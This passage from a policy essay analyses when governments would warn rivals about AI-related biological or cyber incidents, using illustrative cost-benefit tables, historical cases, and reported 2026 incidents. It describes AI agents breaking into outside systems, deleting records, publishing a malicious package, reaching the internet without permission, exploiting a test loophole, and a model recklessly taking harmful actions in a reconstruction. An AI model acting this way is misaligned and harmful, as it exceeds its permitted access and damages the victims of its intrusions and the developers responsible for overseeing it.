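Washington could hardly use the incident channel for such a case. Claude is unavailable in China and Russia, so the government that received the warning might be funding the research. If so, it would learn only how much Anthropic could see, and the scientists would hide their work better next time. A government that wasn't funding the research would still take the warning as an accusation. Elmgren and Koh's proposal excludes incidents that investigators attribute to a state, but here they wouldn't know whether a state was responsible.

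The decision to report is much easier when a terrorist is involved. Suppose American police arrest a man who has used a model to help him grow a dangerous bacterium, and find that he posted a package to an accomplice in Shanghai. Chinese police need the accomplice's name, the tracking number and the symptoms that doctors should look for, but not the method he used to grow the bacterium. Every hour matters, only Chinese police can search for the accomplice in Shanghai, and reporting a criminal is not very embarrassing. The American government would want the same warning if the package were travelling the other way. The duty to report outbreaks to WHO might also apply once people had fallen ill, but a warning at that stage would be late.

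### Sverdlovsk and the missing inspectors

A government that reports a finding about biological weapons also has to explain what it was doing when it made the finding. To measure how dangerous a model is, testers must try to get dangerous help from it. In September Anthropic reported that some of its scientists had, as a test, used Mythos 5.1 to try to design a new or enhanced agent "capable of mass harm." Graders found the plans only marginally feasible. The purpose was defensive and the company published the result, but a suspicious official in Beijing might ask what American government laboratories were secretly doing with the same model.

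Nobody could give that official a reliable answer. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows research for protection. It has no inspectors to check which of these a country is doing. Negotiators spent six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its own biodefence work. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto. Such suspicion is reasonable because, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, American intelligence agencies judged this year that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical programmes.

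The Soviet Union had such a programme when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979. At least 66 people died, most of whom lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind. The KGB confiscated hospital records. The United States asked about the deaths in March 1980, while governments were meeting in Geneva to review the convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They kept to that story for more than a decade, and some Western scientists found it plausible. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

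The inequality explains the silence. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so other countries could do little to reduce the harm, and *L·r* was close to zero. The chance of discovery was high, since rumours reached the West within months, but without inspectors the penalty for lying was small. Telling the truth would have exposed a large secret programme that broke a treaty the Soviet Union had helped create.

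The Soviet government could have announced the leak without revealing anything about how it produced or dried the spores, but it would still have given away the secret that people had inhaled anthrax near a military laboratory. A state that used an AI model in a forbidden weapons programme would face the same problem if something went wrong. No drafting rule or promise of leniency is likely to make a government report that accident, so negotiators should not judge the channel by whether governments use it to report such accidents.

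### Saying that a danger exists without saying how

Governments with no forbidden programme to hide could report that a danger exists without explaining how it works. Scientists tried this in 2011 with research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. That December, an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

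The compromise lasted about three months. Health officials in countries with infected poultry wanted the details so they could look for the same changes in wild viruses. Some of these countries had supplied virus samples for research and expected to see the results. Everyone agreed that people with a legitimate need should get the full papers, but nobody could say who would choose those people or keep the papers from spreading. In February 2012, experts at a WHO meeting favoured full publication. In March, the board read revised versions and reversed itself, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper but only 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

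The Paraphrase researchers avoided this outcome because they had an organisation ready to hold the details and judge each request. The United States and China share no such organisation, and IBBIS could do this for them only if both trusted it. But they may not need one for most findings about AI models. Defenders needed the details of the H5N1 experiments to know which changes to look for, but a transcript of a model explaining how to make a pathogen is much less useful to them. A government that knows only which stage of the work has become easier can still test its own country's models, tighten DNA screening and watch sales of the relevant equipment.

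Just revealing that a danger exists can do harm if the wrong people find out. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Governments therefore have a reason to send such warnings privately. The risk is smaller between two governments that both have good AI models and skilled biologists, since either could discover the danger itself.

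The inequality shows roughly how much to put in the message. Suppose an American developer discovers, and has not yet published, that its model can help novices past a step that used to stop them. With illustrative values, the expected loss *L* is 60, the expected penalty for hiding the finding is 3, and the punishment for speaking up is 10:

| Message | *r* | *V* | Cost of silence | Cost of warning | Net gain |
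|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger exists | 0.2 | 3 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| The danger exists, at this stage of the work, and these safeguards need checking | 0.4 | 8 | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| The model's actual answers | 0.45 | 70 | 30 | 80 | −50 |

The middle message is best because it gives the rival's engineers somewhere to start without including the model's answers, which would do little for their defences but make it much easier for anyone to build a weapon.

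Leaving out the method therefore removes most of *V* for both countries, but their incentives may still differ because *S* may differ. If the model were Chinese and its weights were public, nobody could recall the copies or add safeguards to them. Bessent has already called open-source AI dangerous, and an admission from Beijing would give him an argument for banning Chinese models. If that raised *S* from 10 to 25, China would lose 33 by sending the middle message and 27 by staying silent, so it would stay silent. Washington would need that warning all the more, because anyone in America could download the model.

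The two governments could reduce the difference by agreeing that a warning need not name the model. From a warning such as "Models that score above this level on this test can help with this stage", the rival would learn what to check without being given the name of a company to punish, although it might guess. The governments could also promise not to use such warnings to justify trade restrictions, but the record of travel bans after disease outbreaks suggests they would not always keep that promise.

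Even with equal incentives, neither government would have much reason to send the warning at once. If a week's delay lowered *r* from 0.4 to 0.39, the source state would lose only 0.6. Officials would sensibly use that week to repeat the test, check whether the model's advice would work, and remove anything dangerous from the message. Such a finding should be discussed at a regular meeting between experts, unless investigators have evidence that someone is already acting on it.

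## AI agents that break into foreign systems

A government that learns of a biological danger can usually spend a week checking it. It may have much less time if an AI agent from its country has broken into a foreign power company, because engineers there could discover the intrusion and mistake it for an attack. In 2026, American companies disclosed a series of cases in which their agents had entered other people's systems, and these cases are direct evidence of how quickly such warnings travel.

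### Who told whom in 2026

| Incident | Country harmed | Developer knew | Victim told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | Australia | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the agency that runs the portal); 19 September (prime minister's office) | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face, from 11 July | United States | 20 July | By 21 July | Before 19 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
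| Claude models in three organisations, from April | Unknown | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | Unknown | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 in other organisations, January | Unknown | August | By 9 September | Unknown | 9 September |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a test by Britain's AISI | Unknown | 28 July (AISI) | Unknown | 28 July (AISI is a government body) | 4 August |

The Australian dates come mostly from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out these messages in order. The main sources for the other companies' cases are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

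OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One Claude model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The Medicare agent read internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

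Axios reports that Meta also acknowledged its models had hacked real systems during testing. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had listed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website. OpenAI did not name the website, so any government that publishes such data might wonder whether the site was its own.

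There is less evidence on Chinese developers. Thorbecke describes a test loophole that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited but names no outside victim. DeepSeek's founder has co-written a paper warning that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways, so Chinese engineers evidently know about the problem. The published record depends heavily on who chooses to publish, so it is a poor guide to which country's agents break into foreign systems more often.

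### Slow companies and slow governments

Australians learned of the Medicare intrusion 97 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, and their own government for the rest:

| Stage | Days | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 | The company did not know |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | At least 29 | The company knew and had not yet told anyone in Australia |
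| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | The warning moved slowly through the Australian government |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 5 | The government investigated and prepared its announcement |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which makes the first delay understandable, but the 29 days are harder to excuse. It then sent its warning to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency's security team confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the warning took four more days to reach the officials who coordinate Australia's response to cyberattacks.

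None of the published accounts describes the American government passing a warning to another state. OpenAI and Anthropic contacted the victims directly. The incidents therefore show how slow a company and a receiving government can be, but not how long Washington would hesitate before warning Beijing.

In the Hugging Face case, the American government first heard about the failure from the victim. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, then announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. According to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the FBI knew about the intrusion well before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Chinese investigators would have spent a week looking for an attacker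 before anyone in America could honestly have told them it was an accident.

That week depends on how closely companies watch their agents, so no agreement between governments can shorten it. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp the significance. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such training and testing and is introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). These changes should shorten future delays of this kind.

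Once a company knew about a break-in, it took between a day and a month to tell the victim. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about a day after linking its agents to the break-in, by which time Hugging Face had gone public and the police were involved. It took much longer to tell Medicare, whose operators had noticed nothing. This difference is consistent with companies hurrying when they are likely to be found out, but Anthropic told the two victims it reached in July within three days, including a weekend, although they had not noticed anything either. OpenAI may also have been slow in August because it had so many old records to sort through.

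The Australian reaction is mildly encouraging about *S*, the punishment for speaking up. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and did so in an unacceptable way, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). An earlier warning, sent to a more suitable recipient, would have avoided both complaints. Still, the intrusion has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that investigators also had to check whether the agent had compromised three other government systems.

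Nobody in Canberra seems to have thought that the United States was attacking Australia, so the delay was embarrassing but not dangerous. Between rivals, the same delay could lead to retaliation. That danger would give US officials a reason to hurry that OpenAI did not have in August, but they would also worry about secrets and blame, which hardly matter between allies. It is unclear whether they would end up reporting faster or slower. The company would take just as long to discover the break-in whether the victim was an ally or a rival.

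Thorbecke would like companies and researchers to share information across borders directly, because government hotlines work only after something has gone wrong. Direct contact would also save time after an intrusion. But if an American company emailed a Chinese hospital about one, the hospital might have to report a serious breach to its regulator within hours. The Chinese government would then hear about the American intruder from the hospital before the US government had told it anything. The company should therefore tell the US government no later than it tells the hospital.

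### The same intrusion in a rival's network

A warning can calm a rival that has already found an intruder. But if the rival has noticed nothing, the warning itself reveals that a foreign agent was in its network, and the rival may not believe the explanation. The inequality has to allow for this. Let *A* be what the source state would lose if the rival treated the intrusion as an attack, and assume that a rival that finds the agent by itself always does so. As before, *b* is the chance that the rival believes a warning. The source state then gains by warning if

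*d* × (*A* + *P*) > (1 − *b*) × *A* + *V* + *S*

The source state's own losses from the failure drop out, because all the damage is abroad and the company can stop the agent by switching off its own machines. In these illustrative cases, *P* is 20 and *b* is 60%:

| What the agent does | *d* | *A* | *V* + *S* | Cost of silence | Cost of warning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a hospital's records without disrupting anything | 0.2 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 19 | Stay silent |
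| Shuts down a hospital's computers | 0.9 | 40 | 25 | 54 | 41 | Warn |
| Enters a power grid's control system without causing a blackout | 0.5 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 62 | Stay silent |
| Enters a closely watched military network | 0.9 | 100 | 45 | 108 | 85 | Warn |

A state has a strong reason to warn a rival when its AI agent has caused visible damage. If the agent disables a hospital's computers, the staff already know that something is wrong, so the state has little left to hide. Its warning can tell them which machines to disconnect and give their government an explanation other than an attack. The same reasoning applies to a military network, whose defenders will probably notice an intruder quickly.

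Unfortunately, the quiet theft of hospital records looks much more like the incidents of 2026, several of which the victims had not noticed. The rival would still want to know about it, since patients' records may be exposed and the flaw that let the agent in may still be open. But the rival could do little for the source state in return, so the source state would probably not report the theft.

The power grid is the most worrying case. If Chinese engineers found traces of an American agent in a control system months after it broke in, they could reasonably conclude that the American military had been preparing to cut off the electricity. With these values, though, Washington would gain by warning Beijing only if it thought Beijing was more than 75% likely to believe the warning.

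Either country could suffer any of these intrusions, so the choices would stay mostly the same if the two swapped roles. As with other failures, Washington would have more secrets to lose and Beijing would have more to fear from sanctions, although the victim might learn much of what an American agent could do from its own records anyway.

### Accident or excuse

A government caught spying could also blame an AI agent. Suppose American AI agents enter Chinese power grids ten times. Three intrusions are accidents, and Washington admits all three. The other seven are deliberate, but Washington falsely calls two of them accidents. Three of Washington's five claims of accident are then true, which is the 60% used above.

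Evidence helps only if a liar would have trouble producing it. If honest governments could always supply a piece of evidence and liars could supply it half the time, three of every four claims backed by it would be true. Beijing should then think such a claim 75% likely to be true, which is exactly the level of belief at which Washington would be indifferent between staying silent and giving a warning about the power grid.

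The timing of a message may be the best evidence that it is true, and it reveals no extra secrets. A spy who has entered a power grid unnoticed wants to stay there, and confessing would end that access. The excuse of an AI failure becomes useful only once somebody has found the intruder. If both false claims in the example came after Chinese engineers had discovered the agent, every claim made before discovery would be true. With *b* at 90%, the loss from warning about the grid would fall from 62 to 38, and Washington would gain overall by speaking up.

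A government whose AI agent breaks into a rival's system has a strong reason to warn the rival immediately. If it waits until the victim discovers the break-in, its honest explanation may be indistinguishable from a lie. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in five days after the victim had announced it. Between rival governments, an explanation that late would look like an excuse. An early confession is not conclusive proof of honesty, however. A spy agency might confess because it suspects the victim is about to find its agent, or to distract attention from another point of entry.

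A government could support its claim in other ways:

| Evidence | Why it helps | How a liar could get round it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of everything the agent touched | The victim can check it against its own records | Leave out any access worth keeping | Little |
| Logs of the agent's instructions and actions | They show what its operators asked it to do | Write innocent instructions for a deliberate operation | A lot |
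| A shutdown at an announced time | The victim can see the traffic stop | Stop after taking what it wanted | Little |
| Proof of other victims at home and in allied countries | Spies seldom attack their own side | Attack a few friendly targets as cover | The victims' weaknesses |
| An outside investigation | Someone else can read the full logs | Restrict what the investigators see | A lot, at least to them |

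The list of what the agent touched should come first. OpenAI's email to Australia is a fair model, although it arrived late. It said that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. Australian investigators could look for traces of each action. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. A list like this would mostly qualify if it left out how the agent got in until the victim had fixed the flaw.

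Sharing logs could easily backfire. In all four of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was taking part in a hacking exercise and had been told to break into a machine and retrieve a secret. The target was fictional, and Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. But the first thing a suspicious Chinese investigator would read is an American order to break into a computer. The Medicare agent's logs would look less suspicious because its task was ordinary research.

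An agent's own account of its actions is also unreliable. In July Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on its testing setup, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. About six weeks later, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record while making it clearer that the internet was real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence for this was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to Claude's recklessness and biased reading of the evidence.

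This honest correction makes the company's account more convincing to most readers, but a rival government might think the cover story had changed. The first message should therefore cover only what the agent did, which systems it entered and whether it has stopped. The explanation of why the agent broke in can wait until engineers have tested it.

Such tests are limited evidence that a break-in was accidental. In a reconstruction of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Results like this show that such an accident is plausible, but a government could deliberately use an accident-prone model and then cite the same results in its defense.

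A shutdown is more convincing evidence of an accident when it disrupts the company's own work. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found suspicious records. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and delayed some of its most advanced training. A spy agency faking an accident would be reluctant to halt a leading laboratory's work for weeks. However, outsiders can see only that the traffic has stopped and have to trust the company about the rest.

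The range of victims may be harder to fake. OpenAI's agents broke into its own research systems as well as an Australian government portal. On 25 September, the day Washington announced the incident channel, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). If a similar agent had entered a Chinese ministry that month, these other cases would have been good evidence that nobody in Washington had chosen the target. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published them before China complained.

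Outside investigators could examine the logs without handing them to the rival. Anthropic has given METR, an American research group that tests AI models, access to its records and to staff who may share confidential information. OpenAI allowed METR and another American group, Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. But the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American group's findings about an intrusion into a Chinese military network, and American officials would object to Chinese investigators reading the logs. The two governments would need to agree on investigators before an incident, because finding neutral ones afterwards would take too long.

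### When a state's own operation spreads

Damage to the attacker's own side shows only that an agent went further than intended. NotPetya, the program blamed on Russia, for example, also hit Russia's state oil company. The important distinction is whether anyone ordered the agent into a real foreign system. Nobody ordered the Medicare agent into the Australian portal. But if an intelligence agency sends an agent into a foreign ministry and the agent goes on to disable a hospital, the agency has lost control of an operation that was hostile from the start.

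Such an agency would probably know about the failure sooner than a company would, because its officers would be watching the agent closely. They might also have prepared a way to stop it. But their government would have much less reason to admit the failure. An honest account would reveal the original target and some of the agency's methods, and the rival would punish the espionage as well as the accident. Suppose this raised *V* + *S* for the disabled hospital from 25 to 100. The source state would still lose 54 by staying silent, but it would lose 100 by giving a warning even if the rival fully believed it, so better evidence could not change the decision.

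The government could still help the hospital by sending the addresses of affected machines through the two countries' computer emergency response teams, without saying who sent the agent. This would limit the damage but do little to persuade the rival that the attack was unintended.

Reporting the whole episode as an AI accident would be more tempting. That would be half true, since the agent did exceed its orders, but it would make the next real accident more dangerous. If the rival learned of the deception and *b* fell from 60% to 30%, the source state's loss from warning about an accidental intrusion into a military network would rise from 85 to 115. Its loss from silence would be 108, so it would no longer gain by reporting an intrusion that both governments badly need to hear about.

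Each government as a whole therefore has good reason to forbid its spies from falsely calling an intrusion an accident. But the spy agency that avoids a scandal by lying will seldom be the one that has to explain a real accident by a commercial AI agent years later. A promise to keep false accident claims out of the channel would be more credible if the leaders made it themselves and their intelligence chiefs had to approve any claim of accident before it was sent.
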